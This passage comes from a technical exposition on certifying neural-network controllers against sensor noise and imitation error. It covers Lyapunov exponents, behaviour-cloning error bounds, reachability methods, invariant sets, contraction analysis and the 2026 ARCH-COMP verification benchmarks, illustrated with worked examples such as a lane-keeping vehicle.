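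It still led to a useful training method. Zhang and colleagues penalised the largest change that an allowed error could cause in the action, then used five attacks to search for the most harmful readings. The table gives average rewards for simulated robots.

| Task | Standard training: no noise | Standard: random noise | Standard: worst attack | With penalty: no noise | With penalty: worst attack |
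|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 | 3,523 | 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 | 4,912 | 2,468 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 | 6,624 | 6,074 |

The penalty helped in all three tasks, and by a large margin for the humanoid, though stronger attacks might reduce the rewards further. The theorem is far too loose to explain why the humanoid kept 92 percent of its reward while the hopper kept only 40 percent.

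### How fast trained controllers diverge

Without a proof of incremental stability, one can at least measure whether neighbouring runs move together or apart. The usual measure is the largest *Lyapunov exponent*, the average growth per step of the logarithm of a tiny gap:

- λ = (1/t) ln(gap after t steps / gap at the start), for a very small starting gap and a large t

For the lane-keeping vehicle with gain k, λ is ln|1.1 − k|. This is −0.69 for k = 0.6, −0.05 for k = 0.15 and +0.05 for k = 0.05. Gaps shrink when λ is negative.

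A system with several state variables has one exponent for each independent direction. If the largest is positive but their sum is negative, neighbouring runs separate exponentially while the volume of a small cloud of states shrinks. When the runs also stay within a bounded region, this behaviour is called *chaos*, and nobody can predict far ahead where in the region the machine will be.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured these exponents for three learning algorithms: SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3. They trained each algorithm three times on each of seven simulated tasks. The tasks were moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up and then balancing it, making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run, and making a "cheetah" run. For each trained controller, they started from 20 states, shifted each state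 by 0.0001 in every direction, and tracked the gaps between the shifted and original trajectories for 1,000 steps, rescaling the gaps every 10 steps to keep them small. For comparison, they also measured the exponents for each plant with a controller that does nothing.

With no control, the largest exponent was zero in every task, so the plants neither amplified small gaps nor removed them. Any growth under control therefore came from the controllers. SAC and TD3 made the three simple tasks stable, while Dreamer V3 made them mildly chaotic. All three algorithms produced chaos in the four walking and running tasks.

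In one example with a SAC controller, Young and Pugeault changed the starting angle of the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees. Although nothing in the simulation was random, the runs separated after about 50 steps and earned clearly different total rewards.

These experiments disturbed the state rather than the sensor, but the results also apply to a single sensor error. A wrong reading changes one action, which shifts the next state, and the gap from the undisturbed path then grows in the same way. With Dreamer V3's exponent of 0.169 on the standing task, a gap of 0.0001 would take about 55 steps to reach 1 if it kept growing at that rate. A sensor with one-tenth the error would delay this by only about 14 steps.

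A controller can work well despite a positive exponent. Dreamer V3 had a positive exponent but still balanced the pole with an average reward of 979 out of 1,000, because the cart and pole kept moving within a small region near the goal. Incremental stability can also be more than a task needs. If two identical robots walk at the same speed, one a metre ahead of the other, and neither measures its distance along the road, the gap never closes, yet both may walk well. For such robots, it makes more sense to require that they stay upright than that every run matches a clean one.

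Young and Pugeault's remedy uses the model of the plant that Dreamer V3 learns and plans with. The model predicts three random futures from the current state, and the training loss includes a penalty on how much they differ. The table compares Dreamer V3 with and without the penalty. The last column describes how the penalty affected the reward when Young and Pugeault added Gaussian noise to every observation.

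| Task | Exponent: without / with penalty | Reward: without / with penalty | Reward under sensor noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 0.033 / −0.028 | 870 / 881 | not reported |
| Pole balancing | 0.025 / 0.023 | 979 / 971 | better |
| Pole swing-up | 0.015 / 0.024 | 781 / 866 | better |
| Walker, standing | 0.169 / 0.065 | 973 / 962 | similar |
| Walker, walking | 0.161 / 0.141 | 949 / 951 | better |
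| Walker, running | 0.135 / 0.111 | 646 / 698 | better |
| Cheetah, running | 0.034 / 0.028 | 738 / 675 | similar |

The exponent fell in six tasks but became negative in only one. Changes in the exponent also don't match the noise results very well. The standing walker's exponent dropped the most, but the walker showed no clear gain under noise. The pole swing-up did gain under noise, although its exponent rose. The penalty may therefore help for some other reason, such as steering the machine towards states that the model can predict. With three training runs per task, small differences could also be due to chance. A negative exponent would not be a certificate, since it is the average growth rate of tiny gaps along a few sampled runs.

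### A controller that copies its expert imperfectly

A controller trained by imitation also has *fitting error*, the difference between its action and the expert's in the same state. This error would remain even with a perfect sensor, so a per-step certificate doesn't limit it. The loop can still amplify this error, just as it does the effect of sensor noise.

Suppose the expert keeps the vehicle in its lane with a gain of 0.6, and the vehicle stays within 1 centimetre of the centre in all the recordings. A learned controller with a gain of 0.05 would differ from the expert by at most 0.55 centimetres per action on these recordings, which may look like an excellent fit. Its per-step certificate is 12 times better than the expert's. But if the vehicle starts 1 centimetre off centre under the learned controller, it is 1.3 metres off after 100 steps, even with a perfect sensor.

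Small errors can still grow over time when the expert's loop is stable. A small fitting error can be turned into a bound on the error over a whole run in two ways. If the expert's loop is incrementally stable, the bound requires the fitting error to be small at the states the learned controller visits. If the learned controller's own loop is stable, the fitting error only needs to be small at the states the expert visits. Training measures the error at the expert's states, but usually only the expert's loop is known to be stable, so neither argument is complete.

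Simchowitz and colleagues prove the second version. If the learned loop has constants C and ρ, and the learned controller has Lipschitz constant L, the extra cost of a run is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the total fitting error along the expert's runs. The bound assumes that the cost changes no faster than the state and action do. For the vehicle with a gain of 0.6, the factor is 5.2 for any horizon.

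The older theory gave a more reassuring picture because it dealt with actions from a list. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors compound because a learned controller's actions influence the states it later sees, and derived a bound that grows with the square of the horizon. The basic argument is short. Suppose the learner picks the wrong action with probability p at each step of an expert's run, and each step costs between 0 and 1. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most p, and at worst every step from t to the horizon H then costs 1. Adding this up gives

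- extra cost ≤ p(H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = pH(H + 1)/2

With p = 0.001 and H = 200, the extra cost is at most about 20 out of a possible 200. With H = 2,000, the bound exceeds the maximum possible cost of 2,000, so it doesn't rule out any outcome. The horizon is squared here for the same reason that 1/(1 − γ) is squared in the bound on lost reward.

For a steering angle or a motor torque, p is practically always 1, because a network almost never reproduces the expert's number exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which a learner approximates an expert's continuous response from n samples to within about 1/n, but the probability of an exact match is zero however large n is. The quadratic bound is then vacuous, and the error can grow much faster than quadratically.

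### Two plants that produce the same recordings

Their main theorem concerns plants that are incrementally stable both with the expert in control and with no control at all. The experts are deterministic, smooth and limited in slope. The learner receives n recorded runs without any noise, doesn't know the plant's equations, and can't ask for more data. For a certain family of such problems, some algorithm achieves a fitting error of order n^(−s/k), where s and k describe how smooth and how high-dimensional the expert's response is. But for any algorithm that returns a smooth controller with limited slope, there is a problem in the family on which the extra cost is at least a constant times

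- the smaller of 1.05^H n^(−s/k) and 1/(ML²)

L limits the learned controller's slope, and M limits how fast that slope changes. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 for H = 100 steps and about 17,000 for H = 200. The result also covers controllers that add the same random noise to their action in every state. It holds for every way of using the recordings, including methods that are given the cost.

The core of the proof is a pair of plants, each with two state variables and two actions. With their parameter μ set to 0.2, they are:

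- plant A: x₁ becomes 1.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + u₁, and x₂ becomes −0.3x₁ + 0.6x₂ + u₂
- plant B: x₁ becomes −0.95x₁ + 0.3x₂ + u₁, and x₂ becomes 0.6x₂ + u₂

Each plant has its own expert:

- expert for A: u₁ = −1.2x₁ − 0.3x₂, and u₂ = 0.3x₁
- expert for B: u₁ = 0.95x₁ − 0.3x₂, and u₂ = 0

Under its own expert, each plant's x₁ goes to zero in one step and its x₂ shrinks by 40 percent. If the recordings start with x₁ = 0, then x₁ stays at zero and both experts apply u₁ = −0.3x₂ and u₂ = 0. The recordings are therefore identical and don't show how to react when x₁ is not zero.

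A smooth controller is nearly linear near zero, so the learner effectively has to choose a number c and set u₁ = cx₁ − 0.3x₂. Each step then multiplies an error in x₁ by 1.2 + c in plant A and by c − 0.95 in plant B.

| Learner's choice of c | Factor in plant A | Factor in plant B |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 (expert for A) | 0 | −2.15 |
| 0.95 (expert for B) | 2.15 | 0 |
| 0 (ignore x₁) | 1.2 | −0.95 |
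| −0.125 (best compromise) | 1.075 | −1.075 |

Plant A is stable only when c is between −2.2 and −0.2, and plant B only when c is between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges don't overlap, so every choice of c leaves at least one plant unstable. Even the best compromise lets an error grow about 1,400-fold in 100 steps.

An imitator that ignores x₁ fails in plant A, even though the plant is stable without control. In the uncontrolled plant, a positive x₁ pushes x₂ down, and the lower x₂ then pulls x₁ back. The expert's term −0.3x₂ cancels that pull, so an imitator that copies this term but not the response to x₁ removes the plant's own correction without replacing it.

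With the setup so far, x₁ would stay at zero in every run, because a learner can fit straight lines perfectly. Simchowitz and colleagues therefore start half the runs in a separate region, where the expert's response is a curve that n samples can't determine exactly. The expert's first action there brings the state to zero, but the learner's misses by its fitting error. Even without sensor noise, this miss leaves a small x₁, which the unstable factor then multiplies.

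The learner could avoid the instability by not copying −0.3x₂ near zero, but then it would no longer imitate the expert there. This trade-off leads to the limit 1/(ML²), which is lower for controllers that can bend sharply. Smooth controllers with a small slope also do best on per-step certificates, so a good certificate does not protect against this kind of failure.

### Exceptions to the theorem

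If the learner knows the plant's equations, it can restrict itself to controllers that stabilise the plant, and the argument fails. Memory can also help. Suppose a plant multiplies x by either 1.1 or −1.1 before adding the action, and the learner doesn't know which. A controller that alternates between the actions −1.1x and 1.1x will have the right sign on the first or second step, so an error of 0.01 grows to at most 0.022 before it disappears. A smooth controller that uses only the current state can't do this.

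*Action chunking* is a more practical exception. The controller predicts a sequence of actions from one sensor reading and carries out the whole sequence before taking another. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially in plants that are stable without control.

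For example, suppose the learner in plants A and B ignores x₁ and predicts the expert's next 30 actions from x₂ alone. In plant A, an error in x₁ first grows to 1.6 times its original size, but the later actions don't respond to the resulting change in x₂, so the plant still damps the error on its own. After 30 steps, the error in x₁ is 0.47 times its original size in plant A and 0.21 times in plant B. Chunks of 18 steps or fewer would still be too short for plant A.

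Chunking would be a bad idea for the lane-keeping vehicle because, without correction, its drift grows 17-fold in 30 steps, whether the drift comes from a fitting error, a sensor error or a gust of wind. But many robot arms have a fast built-in controller that moves the joints to commanded positions, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the learner is therefore commanding a stable system.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the plant is unstable without control, any learning algorithm can suffer errors that grow like 2^H, where H is the horizon. This holds even if the controller has memory, randomness or sharp bends. The proof needs many state variables, at least 43 for a horizon of 100.

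Better data can still solve the problem. If the expert's states at each step are spread smoothly over a region, instead of lying on a line such as x₁ = 0, and the expert stabilises the plant, then the performance gap between a smooth imitator and the expert grows only in proportion to the horizon. Adding random noise to the expert's actions in some of the recordings can produce such data. In the example, the noise pushes x₁ away from zero, and the expert's reaction shows whether the plant is A or B. Zhang and colleagues show that noise of a fixed strength is enough to avoid exponential growth, so the expert does not have to be asked repeatedly what to do in new situations. In their tests on the simulated cheetah, adding noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly ask the expert.

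Simchowitz and colleagues also trained controllers on the plants from their proof and measured the largest error in the direction that the expert keeps at zero. During training, the error on held-out recordings fell while the error in operation rose. With ordinary behaviour cloning, the error grew as the theorem predicts. A *diffusion policy*, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting value, did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. Random actions caused larger errors at first, but the errors did not build up, and random actions eventually did better than all the learned controllers. These plants were built to be difficult, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but does not show how often it occurs on real robots.

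Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested policies on 28 common imitation benchmarks and found little support for the idea that the diffusion policy succeeds because its random variation can cancel the error at each step. With the same network architecture, generative policies like this one beat ordinary regression by more than 5 percent on only a few tasks, mostly ones that require high precision. On one of these, hanging a tool on a frame, replacing the random action with the average of 64 samples lowered the success rate only from 80 to 76 percent. The architecture and the use of action chunks mattered more than randomness. The good results for regression don't contradict the theorem, because policies that execute chunks fall outside its assumptions.

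## Certifying the whole loop

A *closed-loop certificate* is a proof about trajectories, such as a proof that a vehicle stays in its lane from every allowed starting position and under every sequence of sensor errors within ε. A per-step certificate can be part of this proof because, for a controller without memory, it guarantees that these sensor errors change each action by at most δ. The rest of the proof must use a model of the plant's motion to show where the changed actions can take the plant.

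### Computing where the plant can go

For a run of fixed length, the most direct approach is to compute the *reachable set*, which contains every state the plant can be in at a given time:

1. Start with the set of all allowed starting states.
2. Widen it by ε to get the set of possible readings.
3. Use a network verifier to bound the actions for those readings.
4. Put the states and actions into the plant's equations and compute a set that contains every possible next state.
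5. Check that this set contains no unsafe state, then repeat from step 2.

Suppose the lane-keeping vehicle has a gain of 0.6, starts within 1 metre of the centre and has a noise bound of 0.1 metres. The true reachable set shrinks from ±1 metre to ±0.56 metres after one step and to ±0.12 metres after 10 steps.

A careless version of step 4 keeps only the range of possible actions. The readings lie within ±1.1 metres, so the actions lie within ±0.66. The next state can then be as large as 1.1 + 0.66 = 1.76 metres, and after 10 steps the set is ±219 metres. This set is much too large because the computation combines a vehicle at the far left with the steering command for a vehicle at the far right.

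Linear relaxation avoids this by bounding the action with functions of the state. Here the action lies between −0.6x − 0.06 and −0.6x + 0.06. Substituting these bounds into the plant's equation cancels most of the 1.1x and gives an exact result. CROWN-Reach, one of the tools Sasaki and colleagues describe, combines linear bounds on the network with polynomial descriptions of the plant's motion for this purpose.

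Even with such bounds, the computer has to store each set in a shape it can handle, and the extra space this adds can grow at every step. This growth is called the *wrapping effect*. Suppose a plant with two state variables rotates its state by 45 degrees at every step, and the computer stores only upright boxes. A square turned by 45 degrees needs an upright box √2 times as wide. The next step rotates that whole box, including the corners that the plant can't reach, so the width grows by a factor of √2 again. After eight steps the true set is back where it began, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

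Zonotopes and other flexible shapes can follow a rotation exactly, but a nonlinear plant bends sets into shapes they don't fit. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces also helps, though the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of state variables.

If a controller works from camera images, certifying the loop also requires converting the set of possible states into a set of possible images. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) do this by dividing the scene into objects. In an image of a two-link robot arm, the first link turns with its joint, while the second turns with its own joint and also moves with the end of the first. The method computes linear bounds on every pixel from a range of joint angles, then passes them through the controller and the plant's equations. This excludes images that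 no arm position could produce but that separate limits on each pixel would allow. The guarantee applies to a real camera only as far as its images match the modelled ones.

### Working backwards from failure

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* starts from the unsafe states and computes which earlier states could lead to them. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest unsafe state, with a negative sign if x is itself unsafe. For a run of T steps, the method computes a value V for each state:

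- V(x, T) = l(x)
- V(x, t) = the smaller of l(x) and the lowest V(next state, t + 1) that any allowed sensor error can cause

V(x, 0) is the closest the plant comes to failure when it starts at x under the worst noise, so x is a safe starting state if this value is positive. In continuous time, the second line becomes a partial differential equation, which a computer solves on a grid of states.

For the lane-keeping vehicle with a gain of 0.05, the range of safe starting positions shrinks as the horizon grows. Suppose the vehicle fails at 1 metre from the centre, and ε is 0.1 metres. Over 10 steps, every start within 57 centimetres of the centre is safe. Over 20 steps the limit falls to 31 centimetres, and over 50 steps no starting position is safe.

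For the taxiing aircraft, Lin and colleagues could calculate the worst sensor error exactly because the steering formula is simple. Their second system was a simulated rover driving around obstacles at night at 1 metre per second. It is controlled by a neural network that imitates a slower optimising controller. In the dark, the rover's position error keeps growing. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy.

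The worst sensor error for a network is hard to find, so they used α,β-CROWN to bound the network's output and assumed that the controller could take any action within those bounds. These may include actions that no sensor error would cause, so the computed unsafe region may be too large but is never too small. Bounding the network at 100 million combinations of position, heading and time took about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and the reachability computation took another 20 seconds.

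The unsafe region was larger for the network than for the controller it imitates. The network's imperfect imitation and the looseness of the output bounds both enlarge the region, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

Lin and colleagues also compared their method with NNV, a tool that propagates sets, on a simpler problem with one obstacle. The comparison allowed position errors of up to 0.5 metres and heading errors of up to 0.1 radians. The table gives the volume of the region that each method could not prove safe, in square metres times radians.

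| Horizon | Hamilton-Jacobi | NNV | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.4 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 |

At 2.5 seconds, the two volumes equal about 9 and 29 percent of the state space. The ratio grows with the horizon because NNV replaced each set with a box at every step, so the wrapping effect built up. A more precise setting reduced the ratio at 1 second from 2.4 to 2.0, but the number of sets then grew too fast for longer horizons. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids the wrapping effect because it keeps its values on a fixed grid. However, its numerical solution is approximate, so a strict proof must also account for that error.

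They tested random sampling on the controller that the network imitates. From every state on the grid, they simulated 10,000 runs with random errors and recorded the rover's closest approach to an obstacle. Sampling missed many states that the reachability method had marked as unsafe, even though the results had settled after about a tenth of the runs, which would normally suggest that more sampling was unnecessary. For several of the missed states, the reachability method also produced a sequence of errors that makes the rover crash, so these were not false alarms.

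The same computation can determine when the rover should use its headlights. For each state, Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover could drive in the dark before growing errors might take it somewhere unsafe even if it then turned its lights on. The rover turns on its lights just before that time runs out.

The main drawback is the size of the grid. With 100 points per variable, the rover's three state variables need a million points. A drone with 12 state variables would need 10²⁴, far more than any computer can store.

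### Verified networks that still cause collisions

The collision-avoidance networks of the ACAS Xu prototype show why a proof about the network can't replace a proof about the whole loop. Katz and colleagues verified many properties of these networks, but each property concerns a single output, so none of them guarantees that two aircraft will stay apart if one follows the network's advice for a whole encounter.

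In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu NNCS is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran checked the whole loop under assumptions that favour the system: the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory at once, and the intruder flies straight. Their method divides the states into small cells and works backwards from collisions to find cells that could lead there. When it can't prove safety, it makes the cells smaller. They eventually found starting positions from which the original networks, without any rounding to cells, steer the aircraft into a collision. Less sensitivity to noise wouldn't have prevented these collisions, because there was no noise. The result applies to the early neural-network prototype of ACAS Xu.

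If a loop is safe without noise, the next question is how much noise it can take. For a controller that picks from a list of actions, a tree search can find the smallest noise bound that allows a failure:

1. At the current state, use a verifier to find the smallest sensor error that would make the controller choose each action. The action it would choose anyway needs no error.
2. Simulate each action to get the next states, and label each path with the largest error it has needed so far.
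3. Always continue the path with the smallest label.
4. Stop when a path reaches an unsafe state. Its label is the answer.

Suppose one path to a collision needs errors of 0, 0.4 and 0.1 metres, and another needs an error of 0.3 metres three times. The second path is more dangerous because a sensor that is never off by more than 0.3 metres can cause it. The search continues paths labelled 0.3 before those labelled 0.4, so it finds the second path first.

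A completed search proves that no smaller noise can cause a failure from that starting state within the horizon, up to the precision of step 1. If the search runs out of time, the smallest label among the unfinished paths is still a valid lower limit on the noise needed to cause a failure. As with the tree search in CROP, the number of paths can grow exponentially, and each new starting state needs a new search.

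### Sets that the plant never leaves

A machine that runs indefinitely needs a guarantee without a fixed time horizon. An *invariant set*, which is a set of states that the plant can't leave in one step under any allowed noise, provides one. The same holds at every later step, so a plant that starts in the set never leaves it, and checking a single step is enough.

With a gain of 0.6, the lane-keeping vehicle moves from x to within 0.5|x| + 0.6ε of the centre. A vehicle within r of the centre therefore stays within r if 0.5r + 0.6ε ≤ r, that is, if r ≥ 1.2ε. This matches the limit found earlier by adding up the effects of all past errors.

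*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) finds such sets for linear plants. The method starts with a guessed limit on the readings, uses a network verifier to bound the resulting actions, and calculates the largest reading that those actions and the noise could ever produce. If this reading is no larger than the guess, the limit holds forever. Otherwise, the method repeats the calculation with a higher guess.

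The calculation needs a plant that is stable on its own. For an unstable plant, Wang and colleagues split off a linear part of the network that stabilises it and treat only the remainder as uncertain. Suppose a network steers the vehicle by −0.6 times the reading, plus a remainder of at most a tenth of the reading. The linear part turns the plant's factor of 1.1 into 0.5. If the vehicle stays within X of the centre, the remainder is at most 0.1(X + ε), and the new limit on its position is

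- (0.6ε + 0.1(X + ε))/(1 − 0.5) = 1.4ε + 0.2X

Starting from X = 0 and using each result as the next guess gives 1.4ε, 1.68ε and 1.736ε, which approach 1.75ε. A guess of 1.8ε gives 1.76ε, and because this is smaller than the guess, the proof is complete.

They tested the method on a linear model of cart-pole with noise in the measured pole angle. A traditional method that describes the network only by a Lipschitz constant could certify noise of at most 0.014 degrees. If the pole was allowed to tilt by up to 0.7 degrees, the new method certified 5.3 times as much noise, or about 0.07 degrees. Many real angle sensors are less accurate than that.

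Testing with random noise again underestimated the worst case. With noise of up to 0.07 degrees, the largest tilt in a million random steps was 0.073 degrees. A noise sequence timed to excite the loop's resonance tilted the pole by 0.44 degrees within 2,500 steps.

The method needs only bounds on the network's output, so it also works for controllers that round their output to fixed levels and so have no Lipschitz constant. The plant's equations can come from data if one can bound the modelling error. Wang and colleagues estimated this error by refitting the model to resampled data, which gives a plausible bound but not a proven one.

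Their training runs are a good argument for certifying over an unlimited horizon. Many of their networks earned a perfect cart-pole reward over a training episode but became unstable when the simulation ran longer.

### Lyapunov functions when the state is only estimated

A *Lyapunov function* V assigns each state a number that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and smaller after every step. For the lane-keeping vehicle with a gain of 0.6 and no noise, V = x² works, because each step reduces V to a quarter of its previous value. The states with V below a fixed limit form an invariant set. With constant noise, V still has to fall whenever it is above some level, but it can't fall all the way to zero.

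Many controllers can't measure the full state and rely on an estimator, an arrangement called *output feedback*. What happens next then depends on the estimate as well as the vehicle's position. Suppose the vehicle is in the middle of its lane but its estimator puts it 1 metre to one side. The controller moves the vehicle 0.6 metres to correct an error that doesn't exist, and x² rises from 0 to 0.36.

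The Lyapunov function therefore has to include the estimation error e. If the estimator halves this error at each step, then without noise

- x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.6 e(t)
- e(t+1) = 0.5 e(t)

and V = x² + e² always falls. In the example it goes from 1 to 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61. For neural networks, engineers usually train V as another network alongside the controller. They search for states where V fails to fall, add those states to the training data, and finally run a verifier over the whole region. Including the estimator can double the number of variables that the verifier has to cover.

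### Limiting how much noise the loop passes on

*Dissipativity* extends the Lyapunov idea to plants under constant disturbance. V may rise, but only by an amount that the disturbance pays for. With d for the disturbance, e now for the deviation that matters and γ for the largest allowed gain, a common form is

- V(next state) − V(state) ≤ γ²d² − e²

Adding this up over a run shows that the sum of the squared deviations is at most γ² times the sum of the squared disturbances, plus V at the start.

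For the vehicle with a gain of 0.6, take the sensor noise n as the disturbance, the position x as the deviation and V = 2x². Then

- V(next state) − V(state) = 1.44n² − x² − 0.5(x + 1.2n)²

The last term is never positive, so the condition holds with γ = 1.2. In the long run, the vehicle's typical (root-mean-square) distance from the centre is at most 1.2 times the typical size of the noise. This bound is useful for noise that is usually small but occasionally large, since a worst-case bound would have to be calculated as if the largest error occurred at every step.

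In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) trained a controller and V together and verified both with α,β-CROWN. They tested this on a simulated pendulum that a motor with limited torque has to hold upright. The table shows the area of starting angles and speeds for which each approach proved the guarantee.

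| Approach | Certified area | Compared with the baseline | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities (baseline) | 0.16 | 1 | 2 seconds |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and V | 8.2 | 51 | 9 minutes |
| Training V only | 10.8 | 68 | 36 minutes |
| Training the controller and V | 12.5 | 78 | 32 minutes |

Most of the gain came from the better analysis. The baseline replaces the pendulum's sine function and the torque limit with looser quadratic bounds, while α,β-CROWN works with the actual equations. Training then enlarged the area by about half. In a second experiment, where the motor's response could be off by up to 25 percent, the final area was only 10 times the baseline's, so the factor of 78 is not typical even for this pendulum.

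The measurements in these experiments were exact, and the disturbance was an extra torque of up to 0.075 newton-metres. A per-step certificate could extend this result to sensor noise by showing that noise within ε changes the commanded torque by no more than that amount. This works only for a controller without memory. Junnarkar and colleagues' controller has two internal variables that noisy readings would also disturb, so the proof would have to cover them too.

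### Proving that trajectories approach each other

The bound Cδ/(1 − ρ) on the gap between a noisy run and a clean one requires a proof that neighbouring trajectories converge, which *contraction* analysis derives from the slopes of the equations. Suppose a neural network steers the lane-keeping vehicle, and a verifier shows that the network's slope is between −1.6 and −0.6 everywhere. The slope of the whole loop is then between −0.5 and 0.5, so every gap at least halves at each step. That gives C = 1 and ρ = 0.5, and the noisy run stays within 2δ of the clean one. A Lipschitz constant of 1.6 wouldn't be enough, because it limits only the size of the slope, not its sign, and so the network could still steer the wrong way.

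With several state variables, the ordinary distance may grow for a while even if the loop is stable. In the earlier example, two variables halve at each step and the first also receives 10 times the second. If distance is measured as |x₁| + 40|x₂| instead, every gap shrinks by at least a quarter per step. The weight of 40 becomes the constant C.

Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained the controller together with a network that chooses such weights, which may vary from state to state. For a simulated drone with 10 state variables, training took under 11 minutes, and the certified region includes tilts of up to 22.5 degrees and speeds of up to 5 metres per second along each axis.

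Certifying a region requires showing that no gap grows for any 10-by-10 matrix whose entries lie within computed intervals. Checking every combination of lowest and highest entries would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests, but an existing theorem reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

The certified rate is slow, with distances shrinking by about 10 percent a second. The weights can differ by a factor of 50 in squared distance, so C is about 7. A constant action error of δ could then keep two trajectories up to 71δ apart. The proof assumes exact knowledge of the state, so bounding δ would again require a per-step certificate. The proof also applies only while the trajectories stay in the certified region, and Harapanahalli and colleagues didn't prove that the trajectories stay there. In their simulations, some trajectories left the region and came back.

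The *incremental gain* combines contraction with dissipativity. It bounds the difference between two runs in terms of the difference between their disturbances, so it doesn't require a known resting point. Computing it for a large network has meant choosing between an analysis that includes every neuron, which gives tight bounds but runs out of memory on deep networks, and one that uses only the Lipschitz constant, which is fast but gives loose bounds.

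*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise whose matrix condition is only as large as the last two layers. For a simulated spacecraft docking with another, the full analysis proved a gain of 1.15, the new method 1.23 and the Lipschitz method 1.79. In a separate test, the full analysis ran out of memory at 80 layers of 50 neurons, while versions of the new method could handle 5,000 layers.

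The plant has to be linear, apart from uncertainties that the engineer can bound. In the docking example, these were errors of up to 5 percent in thruster response. The disturbance also acted on the thrusters, although the equations allow it to enter at the network's input, where sensor noise would appear. Trajectories that approach each other may keep moving together rather than come to rest.

### What the tools could prove in 2026

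ARCH-COMP 2026 gives a good picture of tools that propagate reachable sets. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the four tools that took part were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. The 12 benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the tools settled almost the same cases, though JuliaReach was several times faster on some of them.

All the controllers receive the plant's exact state, so no benchmark tests tolerance of sensor noise. The uncertainty is mostly in the starting state. In principle, a tool could add noise just by widening the set of readings by ε before each use of the network, but this would make every set larger, and some are already too large.

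The easier benchmarks take little time. All four tools proved in at most 3.2 seconds that a car with a neural cruise control keeps a safe distance when the car ahead brakes. The harder ones show large differences:

- **Drone:** CORA proved in 33 seconds that a drone with 12 state variables reaches its target height and stays there. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the range of each starting variable was a hundredth as wide.
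- **Cart-pole:** The controller acts 50 times a second for 10 seconds, so small overestimates can build up over 500 steps. Only CORA proved the requirement, and only after reducing each starting range to 40 percent of its width.
- **Spacecraft docking:** No tool solved this one. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's reachable set grew explosively. JuliaReach succeeded after halving the range of starting speeds.

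Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of docking to its speed limit, which depends nonlinearly on the distance between the spacecraft. Even a small overestimate also makes the proof fail, because at the closest starting point the spacecraft may already be moving at 0.396 metres per second, where the limit is 0.403. Wang and colleagues' 2026 docking result doesn't solve this benchmark, since they built a new controller and bounded its gain instead of the spacecraft's speed.

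The results also depend on details of the model outside the network. In one benchmark, a set of networks tells a pilot when to climb or descend. An aircraft that starts out descending at 22.5 feet per second meets the requirement if the pilot always chooses the middle of the permitted accelerations, but not if the pilot chooses the worst one. For a single pendulum, three tools proved the requirement while immrax found a violation, but they had analysed different systems. The benchmark's controller updates its action every 0.05 seconds, whereas immrax models it as reacting continuously.

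These controllers have at most a thousand neurons, far fewer than some networks that verifiers can handle in isolation. The loop is harder to verify because each step's overestimate becomes part of the next step's input.

### Choosing a method

It makes sense to search for harmful noise before attempting a proof, because one valid counterexample saves the effort. If the search finds nothing, the choice of proof method depends mainly on how long the machine runs and what is known about the plant.

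| Method | Time covered | Model of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Set propagation | Fixed horizon | Known equations, with bounded disturbances |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Fixed horizon | Known equations with few state variables |
| Minimum-noise search | Fixed horizon, one starting state | A simulator and a list of actions |
| Invariant sets (2019 method) | Unlimited | Linear, with bounded modelling error |
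| Lyapunov functions | Unlimited | Known equations, including the estimator's |
| Dissipativity | Unlimited | Known equations plus a bounded unknown part |
| Contraction | While the plant stays in the region | Known, smooth equations |
| Incremental gain | Unlimited | Linear, with bounded uncertainty |

For a short manoeuvre with three or four state variables, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is usually the best choice, since it handles nonlinear motion well and shows which starting states are safe. With more variables, set propagation is more practical. If its sets grow much faster than the spread of simulated runs, it is probably overestimating the reachable states, and splitting the starting set or retraining the controller may help.

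A linear model with a bounded error may be enough for a machine that runs indefinitely near one operating point. Contraction or incremental gain is better suited to a drone that follows changing paths, because the drone has no single resting point to return to. If a machine moves far from any operating point and its equations are known, training a Lyapunov function or a dissipativity certificate together with the controller is more promising than analysing a network that has already been trained.

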